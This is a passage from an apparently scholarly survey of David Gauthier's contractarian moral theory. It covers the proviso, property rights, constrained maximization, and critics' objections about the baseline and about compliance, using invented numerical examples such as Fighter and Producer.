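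Lehning quotes Gauthier's reason for treating these differences as the proper starting point, which is that each person, if alone, would naturally use her abilities to satisfy her own preferences. Gauthier thought a principle that ignored this fact would not be impartial between human beings as agents. To him, impartiality meant measuring everyone's gains and losses in the same way, which is possible even when people start from very different positions.

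### Rights to the results of labour

Owning his powers does not by itself make a farmer the owner of his crops. The proviso forbids his neighbour to take them unless she makes up any loss to him. Gauthier concluded that people have a right in the effects of their labour, which is weaker than a right to exclusive possession of what they produce.

The difference affects how much the neighbour has to give the farmer. Suppose the farmer has a sack of grain and would be just as well off with 8 fish instead, counting his work and his plans for the grain. The sack is worth 14 fish to the neighbour. If she takes it without asking and leaves him 8 fish, he has lost nothing overall, and she has not violated the proviso. Gauthier, following Nozick, called this full compensation.

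Market compensation is whatever the farmer would get if he could refuse to sell. He would then have no reason to settle for 8 fish, because the neighbour would give as many as 14. If they split the gain equally, he would get 11. Full compensation, by contrast, leaves the whole gain of 6 fish with the person who takes the grain.

Full compensation can include profits from trade with other people. As Torek points out, if the farmer had planned to exchange his grain with somebody else, his expected benefit from that exchange counts as part of his intended use. If a third person had been ready to give him 10 fish for it, the neighbour would have to leave him 10. The farmer has no right to a share of what the neighbour gains from the grain, because he could not have expected one in her absence.

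This leaves people's bodies secure but not their property. Nobody may make a farmer worse off by taking his grain, but others may take it if they compensate him for his loss. He therefore can't be sure of having the grain when winter comes, and he can't use it to bargain with anyone prepared to take it on those terms.

### Costs that trade turns into advantages

Pollution is a difficulty for this scheme. Gauthier wrote that nobody should start the bargain worse off than she would be with no interaction. A fisherman downstream of a polluter catches 6 fish where he would have caught 10 without the pollution, yet so far he has no claim against the polluter.

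Gauthier resolved the difficulty by considering what happens when the two men intend to trade. The waste has reduced the downstream catch, so the downstream fisherman wants to buy fish, and the polluter has fish to sell. The polluter gets better terms than he would if the water were clean. The proviso forbids this because he gains by interacting with a man whose situation he has worsened. Torek summarises the resulting rule as requiring people who intend to enter a market together to compensate one another fully for all the costs their activities impose on each other.

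The polluter's act is the same before and after this step, but he can now profit from the downstream fisherman. A polluter whose waste harmed only people he never expected to deal with would owe them nothing under the proviso. This matters a good deal when the parties are very unequal, since a powerful party may not expect to need the people it harms.

### Eve's plot

To explain exclusive ownership of land, Gauthier imagined an island that several families use in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. If she gets it, the others will lose their right to use that land. They will also have to pay whatever price Eve accepts for its produce, whereas before they could take it if they fully compensated her.

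Gauthier tested Eve's claim to exclusive use in two stages. He first asked whether seeking exclusive use would better her situation by worsening that of the others. If it would not, he asked whether anyone who interfered with her claim would better their own situation in that way. The claim becomes a right when the claimant passes this test and the person interfering fails it.

Gauthier now measured gains and losses against the system of common use that the islanders already have, rather than against Eve's absence. Lehning explains that the proviso works cumulatively, so that at each stage people must have at least what they could expect from the stage before. When Eve makes her claim, the others already have the use of the island and rights over their powers and the effects of their labour, and she has to leave them no worse off than that.

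She may be able to do so because secure possession makes planning worthwhile. A family that knows it will keep its land can cultivate it intensively, and may live better on a small plot than it did when it shared the whole island. In return for the plot, Eve gives up her right to use the rest of the island.

Suppose that ten families share 100 acres of equally good land, so each has the use of about 10. Eve, a member of one family, fences off 6 acres. The other nine families have 94 acres left, or about 10.4 each, which is slightly more than before. They may also be able to trade for some of what Eve grows. If she fenced off 15 acres instead, the others would have about 9.4 acres each. Unless trade with Eve made up the difference, they would be worse off than under common use, and she would fail the test.

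With a plot of 6 acres, Eve passes the first stage. For the second, Torek quotes an argument in which Gauthier considered two ways of interfering with her. Somebody might try to return the land to common use. The benefits of Eve's secure possession would disappear and most of the islanders would be worse off, so whoever gained would do so at their expense. Or somebody might try to drive Eve out and take over her exclusive use. Gauthier thought this an even plainer violation, since the newcomer would benefit from the plot simply by making Eve lose it. He concluded that Eve has a right to the land, and with it a right to market compensation for what she grows there.

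This argument depends largely on the prediction that people farm more productively when their possession of land is secure. If secure possession made no difference, Eve could not live as well on 6 acres as she had on her share of the common land, and she would have little reason to want those acres. Gauthier expected the difference to be large. He wrote that private holdings would let people specialise and trade for what they needed, whereas each had previously had to supply everything for herself.

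The proviso allows Eve to gain far more than anyone else, as long as the others do not lose. In the example, the other families each have about 4 per cent more land, while Eve might double her harvest. She does not have to bargain with them over the benefits of enclosure, because her right to the plot comes before any agreement and is part of her baseline. If Gauthier had treated the enclosure as a joint project, its benefits would have counted as cooperative surplus, and the other families could have claimed a share under his bargaining rule.

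### What people bring to the bargain

By the end of the derivation, each person has a right to his own person, to the fruits of his labour, and to any goods he has acquired or traded for and whose exclusive possession is mutually beneficial. Gauthier's bargainers need these rights before they can start, whereas Buchanan's A and B had none until they signed a contract. Gauthier admitted that the phrase "morals by agreement" could mislead anyone who expected rights to come out of the agreement. Lehning found this odd in a contractarian theory, and thought the theory would be stronger if the parties had first agreed on the rights.

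As Torek emphasises, Gauthier thought it rational to accept the proviso only so far as one expects to gain from cooperating with the people it protects. He did not suppose that people would observe these rights out of respect for one another. The proviso forbids the Hobbists' plan to kill the Green People and carry off what they have made. The Greens' claim to their island needs a further argument like the one for Eve's plot, because the Purples could have used the land in the Greens' absence. But the Greens have nothing to offer, so the Purples expect no gains from cooperation that would give them a reason to accept the proviso.

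## Why Gauthier thought self-interested bargainers would accept the proviso

Gauthier couldn't appeal to the wrongness of raiding to explain why Fighter shouldn't raid, because he had ruled out prior moral assumptions. Saar (2021), in *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights*, explains that on Gauthier's view one person's preferences give another a reason to act only if the other happens to care about them. Fighter therefore isn't making a mistake if he is indifferent to Producer's losses.

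In 1979 Gauthier put the proviso under a separate heading, acquisitive justice, and left it to speculation. By 1986 he argued instead that rational people would not keep agreements based on predation, so a predator who wants lasting cooperation has to give up the baseline that predation gives him.

### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier imagined a society in which masters keep slaves by force. The masters spend heavily on coercion and the slaves suffer from it. The masters notice that both sides would be better off if the slaves served willingly, because masters and slaves could share the money saved. So the masters free the slaves in return for a promise to keep serving.

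In an invented example with one master and one slave, the slave produces 10 units of goods a year. The master takes 8 and spends 3 of them on overseers, leaving him 5. The slave keeps 2, but the beatings are as bad for him as losing another unit, so he has the equivalent of 1. Under the agreement, the master dismisses the overseers, and the former slave hands over 6 units and keeps 4. The master is then better off by 1 unit and the former slave by the equivalent of 3.

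But once the overseers have gone, the former slave can work for himself and keep all 10 units. The agreement looked attractive only compared with the 1 unit he had under the whip, so Gauthier concluded that the former slave would stop serving. *24. Morals by Agreement* reproduces a passage in which Gauthier imagined someone seizing the products of his labour and then proposing a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

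The story is persuasive, but it leaves two gaps. First, the former slave stops serving because he does better by stopping, and a purely selfish person has the same reason to break almost any agreement, fair or unfair. Gauthier has to explain why rational people would keep the fair ones. Second, the master might bring the overseers back. According to Saar, Buchanan and the philosopher Gilbert Harman both replied that the master could always return to coercion, which gives the former slave a reason to keep his promise.

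### Whether the predator would go back to predation

Gauthier replied to Buchanan that the threat is unreal, because returning to the natural distribution would benefit nobody. In one of Buchanan's examples, A has 10 units and B has 2 while they fight, and they have 15 and 7 after they disarm. Suppose that 11 units originally fall on each of them, so B hands over 4 to keep the peace. If B stops handing over the 4 units but remains peaceful, each has 11. A has lost 4 units, but he would lose one more by going back to the fight. B can therefore keep his 11 units without much fear. According to Torek, Gauthier thought that rational people in Buchanan's simple world would each keep whatever falls on them.

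With other numbers the threat is credible. If only 8 of the 22 units fall on A, he would rather fight for 10 than accept peace without compensation. Fighter would also rather keep fighting if the only agreement he and Producer can make is to stop. The master would rather restore slavery if he could make only 3 units by himself but 5 by restoring it at the old cost.

A return to predation leaves both parties worse off than they were under the agreement. But once the victim stops handing over what was agreed, the predator must choose between predation and a peace in which he receives nothing from the victim. Gauthier's argument therefore works only when the stronger party would lose more by fighting than he would gain, so it fails when predation is profitable and the weaker party most needs protection.

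### Rewarding predation invites more of it

Gauthier also argued that people who accept a baseline shaped by predation encourage others to prey on them before bargaining. This argument applies even to a predator who would carry out his threats.

Suppose Fighter is now so bad at raiding that a season of it leaves him with 1.5 widgets, fewer than the 2 he could make alone, and leaves Producer with 2 instead of 4. Fighter would normally have no reason to raid. But if Producer will bargain from whatever each had in the season before the talks, one season of raiding lowers Producer's baseline from 4 widgets to 2 and Fighter's from 2 to 1.5. They still make 10 widgets together and split the surplus equally, so Fighter's share rises from 4 widgets to 4.75. He loses half a widget once and gains three quarters of a widget in every later season.

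If Producer will bargain only from 4 and 2, whatever has happened in the meantime, Fighter loses half a widget by raiding and gains nothing. A rule against counting the gains of predation therefore removes a reason for predation that the bargain would otherwise create.

The argument gives Producer a reason to have a policy of turning down bad deals, but the policy deters only people who know about it in time. If a stranger has already robbed him, nobody else is watching and the two will never meet again, turning down a bad deal deters no one and only loses him the deal. Gauthier responded by asking which dispositions a rational person would choose to have, instead of which act would benefit that person most on each occasion.

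### Constrained maximization

Gauthier had already argued in 1979 that if it is rational to make an agreement, it is rational to keep it, because agreements are useful only when people can expect each other to comply. But someone can want others to rely on him and still gain by cheating them. Gauthier quoted David Hume's description of a "sensible knave", who follows honesty as a general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions.

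In 1986 Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever serves him best, given what others do. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to keep them too, even when he could gain by cheating. He does not restrain himself in this way with people he expects to cheat.

The difference between straightforward and constrained maximizers matters in the prisoner's dilemma. The police have arrested two partners in crime who had promised each other to stay silent. In Saar's version, each serves 2 years if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, he serves 1 year and the other serves 10. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever his partner does, so two straightforward maximizers both confess and serve 5 years each. Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other keep their promise and serve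 2 years each.

People must be able to recognize one another's dispositions, because a straightforward maximizer would like to pass for an honest man and then cheat. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, says the central step of the argument is that people are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if he is one. A constrained maximizer therefore gets more chances to cooperate, and these may be worth more than the chances to cheat that he gives up.

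Whether they are worth more depends on the numbers. Suppose a prisoner's partner comes at random from a population of constrained and straightforward maximizers. The table uses Saar's prison terms and invented rates of detection. If two constrained maximizers fail to recognise each other, both confess. If a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained one, he stays silent while his partner confesses.

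| Share of constrained maximizers | Chance that two of them recognise each other | Chance that one is fooled by a cheat | Average sentence, constrained | Average sentence, straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 4.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |

In the second row, people still judge one another better than chance, but cheats do better than constrained maximizers. Constrained maximizers would come out ahead only if they judged others more accurately or made up more of the population.

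The table also takes the mix of dispositions as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor entering a population that simply follows rules. When two rational actors choose their dispositions strategically, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

Gauthier also held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would benefit the person more. A prisoner who has already convinced his partner that he will stay silent might ask what he still gains by doing so. A defender of Gauthier can answer that a prisoner who would confess at that point was never a constrained maximizer, and that his partner would probably have noticed. That answer explains why the prisoner would want the disposition beforehand, but it leaves open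 whether he now has a reason to serve an extra year.

Koons points out that even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that being trustworthy is in a person's interest. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, likewise treats the case for a cooperative disposition as logically independent of Gauthier's view of fair terms. This matters in the case of the freed slave, whose agreement gives him 4 units instead of the 1 he had in slavery. If slavery is the baseline, the agreement is mutually beneficial, and a constrained maximizer who keeps all such agreements would go on serving.

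### Refusing unfair terms

To release the slave from his promise, Gauthier distinguished between two kinds of cooperative people. A broadly compliant person will cooperate on any terms that are better for him than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant person will cooperate only if the terms are at least roughly fair to him. Gauthier judged fairness by his bargaining rule, applied from the baseline that the proviso allows.

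Suppose Producer is broadly compliant and Fighter knows it. Fighter can raid, which leaves each of them with 2.5 widgets, and then offer Producer 2.6 to work together. Producer accepts because 2.6 is more than 2.5, and Fighter keeps the other 7.4 of the 10 they make together. If Producer is instead narrowly compliant, he rejects anything much below 6, his share when bargaining starts from what each could make alone. Fighter then gets 2.5 by raiding or 4 by accepting fair terms, so he does better to leave Producer alone.

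This argument improves on the claim that the predator's threat is unreal, because Fighter prefers fair cooperation to raiding even though he would raid if there were no deal. It works only if Fighter gains more from fair cooperation than from predation. If raiding brought him 4.5 widgets, Producer's refusal to accept a worse deal would not stop him, and Producer would lose whatever that deal would have given him.

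In a society where everyone is narrowly compliant, and so refuses unfair terms, people who demand more than a fair share find no partners. Koons explains that, on Gauthier's account, this gives each person a compelling reason to be just. A would-be predator respects the proviso because his potential partners insist on it. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that each of those partners would do better to accept the occasional unfair deal and leave others to deter unfair demands.

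Gauthier had a second argument for narrow compliance, which Saar sets out. He assumed that people are equally rational, and took this to mean that a disposition is rational for one person only if it is rational for everyone. Broad compliance is not rational for everyone, because if one person will accept almost anything, the others do better to hold out for more. Neither is greed, since it benefits a person only if others are willing to accept less than their share. Narrow compliance is the only disposition that everyone can rationally adopt together.

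Self-interest alone doesn't require everyone to have the same disposition. If Fighter is greedy and will not change, Producer may do best to accept whatever he is offered, and if Producer will accept anything, Fighter does best to stay greedy. Each choice is then rational given the other, but the result is very unfair to Producer. Gauthier could exclude this outcome only by assuming that equally rational people must choose alike, and Harman criticised his use of that assumption.

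### The claim that the proviso is impartial

People could deter predators by insisting on any of various standards of fairness, as long as the standard gave predators no credit for what they had taken. To show that the proviso could serve as a moral standard, Gauthier argued that it was impartial as well as rational. Lehning explains that Gauthier considered the question from the points of view of an actual bargainer, who knows his own strengths and weaknesses, and an ideal actor, who wants to do as well as she can for herself but doesn't know which member of society she is.

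Gauthier's ideal actor does not care about other people. She wants to deal with them when she expects to benefit, and to avoid dealings that others force on her. She would make her neighbours worse off if she alone could do so, but because she might turn out to be anyone, she cannot write a rule that favours her. Gauthier therefore concluded that she would choose the proviso.

Her ignorance resembles that of Rawls's parties behind the veil, but it serves a different purpose. It prevents her from tailoring the rules to her own talents, but the rules she chooses still let talented people keep the advantages their talents bring.

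None of this gives Fighter a reason to stop raiding, because he knows he is Fighter. His reason has to come from what he expects to gain by cooperating. Gauthier wanted the two points of view to agree, so that a rule supported by self-interest would also deserve to be called moral. Lehning objects that Gauthier conflated morality, impartiality, justice and not taking advantage. If impartiality just means not taking advantage, and the proviso defines taking advantage, then calling the proviso impartial adds little to saying what it forbids.

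### Gains from cooperation and equal rationality

Gauthier limited the proviso to people who expect to gain from cooperating. In his theory, as Saar puts it, people therefore have rights only as potential cooperators, not because of anything in their nature.

The gain from cooperation also has to be large enough to replace what predation would bring. Suppose that the master could make 3 units alone and the former slave 10, and that they could make 15 by working together as free men. If they split the surplus of 2 equally, the master gets 4, which is more than he could make alone but less than the 5 he got from slavery. He has a self-interested reason to respect the proviso only if free cooperation adds more than 4 units to what they could make separately. If they made 19 units together, for example, he would get 6.

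Gauthier also had to explain why some unfair arrangements have lasted for generations. Gauthier (1986) argued that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and that where it survives, it depends on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. He thought all of these undermine the equal rationality on which an impartial morality depends. A freed slave may keep serving because his masters have taught him that he owes them service, and we can reasonably call this a failure of rationality. It is less clear why an unarmed man who gives in to an armed one should count as less rational than his opponent.

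Uzan-Milofsky (2006) argues in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Gauthier built morality into his idea of a fully rational person. His bargainers all want to leave the state of nature and pursue mutual advantage, which in effect gives them equal bargaining power and makes them impartial from the start. This criticism is most damaging to the claim that a disposition must be rational for everyone if it is rational for anyone. It is less damaging to the argument about incentives, since Producer can have a selfish reason not to reward raids even when Fighter is stronger.

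## The objection that the baseline is arbitrary, 1988 to 1994

Gauthier's case against rewarding predators assumes that people can tell predation from legitimate advantage. The proviso distinguishes them by comparing how each person fares with how they would have fared in the other's absence. From 1988, critics made two objections to this test. The first is that it gives wrong or unstable verdicts, which a better definition might correct. The second is that there is no particular reason to use the other's absence as the baseline, so Gauthier could have reached a different morality by choosing a different baseline.

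### Harms that the test excuses

Suppose a farmer can save one sack of grain from a flood only by turning the water onto his neighbour's field, where it will destroy a hundred sacks. The proviso allows this because it doesn't require the two losses to be proportionate. Hubin and Lambeth thought that an adequate version would require some proportion between them, but they did not work out such a version.

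Adding such a requirement is difficult because Gauthier measured losses by each person's own preferences and took care never to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He therefore could not weigh two farmers' losses just by counting sacks. He might compare fractions, as his bargaining rule does. A farmer who stands to lose a hundredth of what he has could then not destroy everything his neighbour has, but Gauthier would still have to define what counts as having nothing.

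In another of Hubin and Lambeth's cases, one slave owner is horribly cruel and a second is even worse. If the first were absent, the second would own all of the first's slaves. The first owner profits from his slaves, but they are better off than they would be without him, so the proviso does not forbid him to keep them. Hubin and Lambeth noted that Nozick's theory has similar trouble with people who do a wrong that someone else would otherwise have done.

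We could repair the definition to handle this case by assuming that everyone else would obey the proviso in the first owner's absence. The second owner would then leave the slaves free, and they are much worse off under the first owner than they would be if free. The repair isn't circular, because if the first owner were gone and no third person was waiting to enslave these people, the original test would forbid the second owner to enslave them.

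This doesn't help when the alternative to the wrong is a natural disaster. A man might pull a stranger out of a river and then force him to work. Without the man, the stranger would have drowned, so the forced labour leaves the stranger no worse off. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, proposes imagining that the agent never existed but that the benefits and costs he had already brought about came from some other source. The stranger is then alive and free, so forcing him to work makes him worse off. Spafford applies this to a proviso that governs only the acquisition of ownership, but it works equally well for other conduct.

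### How long an absence to imagine

Spafford's device also answers part of Hubin and Lambeth's question about how long an absence we should imagine. If we imagine that the agent never existed, a father who abuses his daughter has not worsened her situation unless her life is so bad that she would be better off never having been born.

The test becomes too strict if we imagine the agent away only for the moment. Two people who have helped each other for years may both want the same object one afternoon. The loser would have got it if the winner had been elsewhere, and the winner may be better off for having beaten someone, because she feels more secure or gains a reputation. The proviso then forbids her to win, although the two have gained a great deal from knowing each other.

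Spafford counts the daughter's existence as a benefit that her father has already provided. We therefore compare her life with the life she would have had without him, and the abuse counts as making it worse. But this method also holds fixed the years of help between the two friends, which leaves only the afternoon's contest to compare. The winner then violates the proviso again, so the difficulty about competition remains.

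The test's result also depends on the kind of absence imagined. According to Lehning, Gauthier defined a person's basic endowment as what she can use and nobody else could use in her absence. Baier (1988) pointed out in *Pilgrim's Progress* that if the person is absent because she is dead, other people can use her body. A patient could receive her kidney, so the kidney would not be part of her basic endowment. Gauthier can avoid this result by imagining that she never existed, or that she has gone away and taken her body with her. But he needs a reason to prefer these kinds of absence to death, and the obvious reason is that her body is hers, which is the conclusion he wanted the test to establish.

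### Acts that the test wrongly forbids

Hubin and Lambeth also found the proviso too strict. In one case, a bounty hunter catches a fugitive and returns him to the person he injured, for a fee that exceeds the cost of the search. The hunter is better off than he would be in the fugitive's absence. The fugitive is worse off than he would be in the hunter's absence, because nobody else would have caught him. The proviso therefore forbids the capture, though it seems permissible. It may also forbid a victim to punish her attacker if the punishment deters others and leaves her safer than if the attacker had never existed.

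Hubin and Lambeth suggested treating the proviso as part of an ideal theory, which describes what justice requires when everyone complies. In a world where nobody has wronged anyone, there are no fugitives to catch. This reading serves Gauthier's main purpose, since his baseline describes how people would stand if none had preyed on the others. It also supports the assumption that the second slave owner would keep the proviso. However, a proviso for an ideal world gives the victims of actual predation no guidance on what they may do about it.

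The proviso is harder to repair against the cases about preferences. Hubin and Lambeth challenged Gauthier's assumption that using another person's body always interferes with that person's own use of it. They imagined Dr. Demento, who has a drug that puts people in a trance for eight hours and leaves them fully rested. At night he uses their bodies for work in his laboratory and for much worse, and they never find out. He gains from this, and their daytime lives are the same as anyone else's.

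Gauthier could reply that Demento's victims would prefer him not to use them. If a person is worse off whenever one of her preferences goes unsatisfied, even without her knowledge, then Demento worsens his victims' situation. This reply answers the Demento case, but it makes whether someone is worse off depend on what she happens to want.

Someone can exploit the proviso by changing what other people want. In one example, Manny stunts his children's intellectual and social development and uses psychological and neurological techniques to make them desire only to serve him. He then lives off their work. The proviso permits this because the children satisfy their preferences more fully in his presence than in his absence, yet he seems as clearly a parasite as any slave owner.

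It is hard to judge the children's situation by the preferences they would have had without Manny's interference, because every parent shapes what a child wants and children have no settled preferences beforehand. To distinguish Manny's methods from an ordinary upbringing, we need a view about what he owed his children from the start.

Counting other people's preferences can also rule out too much. Ellen is thinking of taking up bodybuilding. Her former partner Todd hates the idea, which makes her keener, partly out of spite. Todd has left on a spaceship that will never return, and nobody can tell him what she decides. If she goes ahead, she gains by frustrating his preference, and he is worse off by the same measure that condemned Demento, yet she clearly has a right to do it.

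Hubin and Lambeth could not see how to avoid both of these results. If we count only the effects on people's lives, Demento does not harm his victims. If we count all their preferences, Ellen harms Todd. If we counted what Demento's victims want done with their own bodies but ignored what Todd wants Ellen to do with hers, we would be using the ownership of bodies to decide which losses count, when the proviso was supposed to explain that ownership.

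### The two farmers

The case with the most direct consequences for bargaining concerns two farmers. Old McDonald farms one end of a valley with great success when young McDougal moves into the other end and farms badly. Both men are very competitive. Each would most like to outdo a neighbour, would next prefer to have the valley to himself, and would least like a neighbour to outdo him.

On an invented scale, McDonald has 12 and McDougal has 6, and each would have 10 if the other were absent. The proviso therefore forbids McDonald to farm as well as he can, unless holding back would leave him with less than 10. Hubin and Lambeth thought he had every right to use his abilities to the full and was not taking advantage of McDougal by doing so.

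Suppose McDonald can hold back just enough to leave himself with 10 units and McDougal with 7, and these figures become the baseline. If he farms at full strength, their total rises from 17 to 18. If they can transfer units to each other and split the extra one equally, McDonald ends up with 10.5 and McDougal with 7.5. McDonald has to give up 1.5 units for permission to farm at full strength. Hubin and Lambeth objected that the proviso gives McDougal bargaining power he has done nothing to deserve. They added that McDonald might do worse than if he had farmed alone, but Gauthier's exception should prevent that, since it never requires him to go below 10.

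Some people might think that McDonald does owe something. The economist Robert Frank argued that less successful people provide a service to more successful ones, who enjoy feeling superior to them, and that justice requires payment for it. Hubin and Lambeth answered with two of Gauthier's Crusoes, one energetic and one lazy, on equally well-supplied islands. If both want to be ahead of somebody else, the energetic one violates the proviso by working hard, even if neither knows that the other exists. Yet Gauthier had used the Crusoes to show that such inequality is not unjust.

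### Whether the parties care about each other

Gauthier could reply that he meant the proviso only for people who take no interest in one another's interests. If McDonald doesn't care how McDougal is doing, his own success is worth 10 with or without a neighbour, so he gains nothing from McDougal's presence. This assumption also rules out Ellen's spite and the pleasure of beating a friend in a contest. The reply doesn't affect the cases of Manny and the slave owners, who can profit from other people without caring about their welfare.

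Hubin and Lambeth thought the stipulation unjustified. Hobbes, whom Gauthier otherwise followed, had named three sources of conflict: competition for gain, fear for one's safety, and glory. The last two often depend on how a person compares with his neighbours. Hubin and Lambeth also argued that even someone who wants only gain has reason to care about his relative position, because people who are richer, stronger or more intelligent than those around them are more likely to get what they want. Finally, if real people care how they compare with others, the fact that people who don't care would agree to certain terms may not justify those terms to real people.

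The argument from gain is weaker once the proviso is in place, because McDougal no longer has to fear that a stronger neighbour will rob him. The argument about justification is harder for Gauthier to answer, because he offered the bargain as a reason for actual people to accept moral rules. A real McDougal might ask why his dislike of being outdone counts for nothing. Gauthier could reply that envy gives nobody a claim on a neighbour's harvest, and most people would agree, but that reply is already a judgement about which losses give people claims.

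Gauthier could also deny that examples settle the matter, because he said he trusted theory over intuition. Hubin and Lambeth answered that their cases also cast doubt on whether rational people would bind themselves to his principles. McDonald's case supports their answer, since he has to pay to use his own skill.

### Liberties to use things and rights to keep others out

Torek instead accepted the proviso and asked what it implies about property. He began with Buchanan's simple world, where Gauthier expected people to keep whatever fell on them. Torek supposed that where an object lands is pure chance, and that if it had not bounced off your head, it would have fallen on the ground, where I would have found it.

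Suppose 11 units fall on A and 11 on B. In B's absence, A could have collected all 22. If A takes 4 of B's units, he has 15, still fewer than 22, so he has not bettered his situation through interaction with B. The proviso therefore lets A take the units, and by the same reasoning it lets B take them back. Torek could see no rational or moral significance in whose head a good happens to hit. What each person would have in the other's absence can't serve as the starting point either, because each would be assigned 22 units when only 22 exist in total.

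Producer's claim to his widgets is safer, because nobody would have had them if he had been absent. But most products depend partly on something that would have existed anyway. A crop depends on fertile soil as well as the farmer's work, and others could have used the soil if the farmer had been absent.

Gauthier had argued that a farmer may go on farming even if a neighbour would otherwise have used the field. Torek added that the neighbour may then take part of the harvest. In an invented example, the farmer gets 10 sacks from the best field in the valley, and the neighbour gets 6 from a poorer one. Without him, she would have farmed the good field and had 10. If she takes 4 of his sacks without compensation, she has only what she would have had without him, so the proviso does not forbid it. If he farms so badly that the good field yields only 3 sacks, she may take them all, since she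 would still have only 9.

The neighbour does not have to want the crop itself. In another of Torek's cases, the farmer grows corn, and his neighbour is allergic to it. She seizes the corn and burns it on her own land for the minerals it has drawn from the good soil, then plants wheat. If the farmer had been absent, she would have planted her wheat in the good field, with no corn to seize and burn first.

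If the neighbour takes 4 of the farmer's 10 sacks, he may take them back, because he would have had all 10 in her absence. The proviso permits any division between 10 sacks for him and 6 for her and 6 for him and 10 for her, and each would be a different baseline. If they then split a cooperative surplus equally, the farmer's final share could vary by 4 sacks, depending on who had seized what last.

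Torek also rejected Gauthier's argument for Eve's exclusive right to her plot. He thought Gauthier had used "exclusive use" in two senses. It could mean that the other islanders have a duty to keep off the land, but the proviso judges actions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the existence of a duty violates it. Or it could mean that the others actually keep off the land, in which case the test should be whether someone who then enters it takes advantage of Eve.

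Torek imagined a man named Proudhon, after the French anarchist who declared that property is theft. Proudhon takes some of what Eve has grown and pays her full compensation, so she is no worse off than she would be in his absence. The other islanders may suffer if Eve farms less productively as a result, but Proudhon gains nothing from their presence. Gauthier might want him to pay market compensation, but Torek answered that Eve could not have sold him anything in his absence.

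Torek concluded from these cases that people have extensive liberties but few rights against interference. Someone with a liberty to use a field does no wrong by using it, but others may permissibly get in her way. He thought such people might reach a stable pattern in which each puts a lot of effort into guarding what she is using and little into seizing what others use. They would do this out of prudence, not because they owed it to one another. The result is close to Buchanan's natural distribution of natural materials, except that nobody may force anyone else to work.

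A defender of property could treat interference with someone's ongoing use of a thing as aggression and forbid it. Torek considered this response but saw that, to produce property as we know it, "use" would have to include keeping a thing to sell or give away later. The rules of ownership would then be part of the ban on aggression instead of following from it.

Spafford later reached a similar conclusion about ownership from his own version of the proviso. If a woman refuses to give a sick man her kidney, he is no worse off than if she had never existed, since he would not have had her kidney then either. If she stands in the only doorway to his office and he may not push past her, he is worse off, because he could have walked in if she weren't there. Spafford therefore allows people to own themselves, in a weaker sense than usual, but almost nothing outside their bodies.

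### Why absence and not some other comparison

Gauthier insisted that starting from what each person would do alone was "in no way arbitrary". Lehning replied that this is a substantive moral starting point and drew on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's criticism of Nozick. Cohen had pointed out that Nozick compares a person's taking of land with only one alternative, in which the land stays open to everyone.

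Suppose two people each grow 5 sacks on open land. One of them fences it all off, hires the other for 6 sacks and keeps 14. Both are now better off. But if they had owned the land jointly, neither could have fenced it without the other's consent, and the second person could have held out for an equal share of 10. He has therefore gained 1 sack if we think the land was unowned, but lost 4 if we think it belonged to both. Lehning found that Gauthier, like Nozick, assumes that land starts out unowned and that anyone may take it.

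A baseline that compares a situation with other people's absence depends on who is assumed to be absent. Lehning reports Cohen's remark that the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, in a world of isolated people, would live by picking fruit like anyone else. Gretzky's talent would still be worth a fortune if one spectator were absent, but nothing if all of them were. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Lehning also quotes, saw no prospect of finding out how each of us would fare without any social cooperation.

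In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) accepts that it would be irrational to comply with terms that worsen one's condition, but asks what baseline the terms should be measured against. He uses what would happen if the parties failed to agree, whereas Gauthier used what would have happened if they had never met. If Fighter would raid Producer without an agreement, Producer's baseline is 2.5 widgets on Viminitz's view, instead of 4 on Gauthier's.

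Spafford gave the best answer to the charge of arbitrariness. He argued that we can identify who is responsible for a loss by comparing what happened with what would have happened if each person had been absent. For example, one person might pour a bucket of sand into a house while another watches and doesn't help to clean it up. The owner would have been better off if either had acted differently, but only the pourer's absence would have kept the house clean. Spafford also considered comparing what people do with what would have happened if they had done nothing, but he rejected this because of cases like the following. Others carry a woman into a doorway against her will, and when a fire starts, she stays there and blocks the way out. She is responsible for the injuries of the person trapped inside even though she has done nothing.

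Spafford's argument gives a reason to use the agent's absence as the baseline for judging whether he has worsened another's situation. It does not support Gauthier's further condition that the agent must profit from the other's presence. A polluter who kills the fish downstream is responsible for the loss by Spafford's test, but Gauthier's proviso allows him to keep polluting. Spafford also relies on the moral premise that an acceptable theory of duties must not let people make others worse off at their own discretion, and Fighter has no reason to accept that premise.

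Despite these difficulties, Hubin and Lambeth called the idea of bargaining from a situation free of rights violations "a major attraction" of Gauthier's theory, and they did not favour a baseline that counts threats or conquest. They objected only to his using the proviso to specify what the rights are. Torek likewise concluded that defenders of property need a richer moral foundation. A contractarian could try to supply the missing rights by having the parties agree on them first, as Lehning proposed, but that earlier agreement would need a baseline of its own.

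## The objection that self-interest gives no reason to insist on the proviso

Even if the parties could agree on what the proviso forbids, they would still need a reason to hold one another to it. On Gauthier's account, Fighter leaves Producer alone because Producer is narrowly compliant and will refuse an unfair deal. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman argued in 1987 that refusing unfair deals hardly ever benefits the person who refuses.

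### One refusal among many

When Producer is Fighter's only possible partner, Fighter loses everything he hoped to gain if Producer refuses. Suppose instead that Fighter can choose among a thousand producers and deals with one each season, without knowing how that producer will respond. He can offer fair terms, which any producer would accept, and get 4 widgets. Or he can raid first and then offer 2.6, as before. He then gets 7.4 widgets if the producer accepts and 2.5 if the producer refuses.

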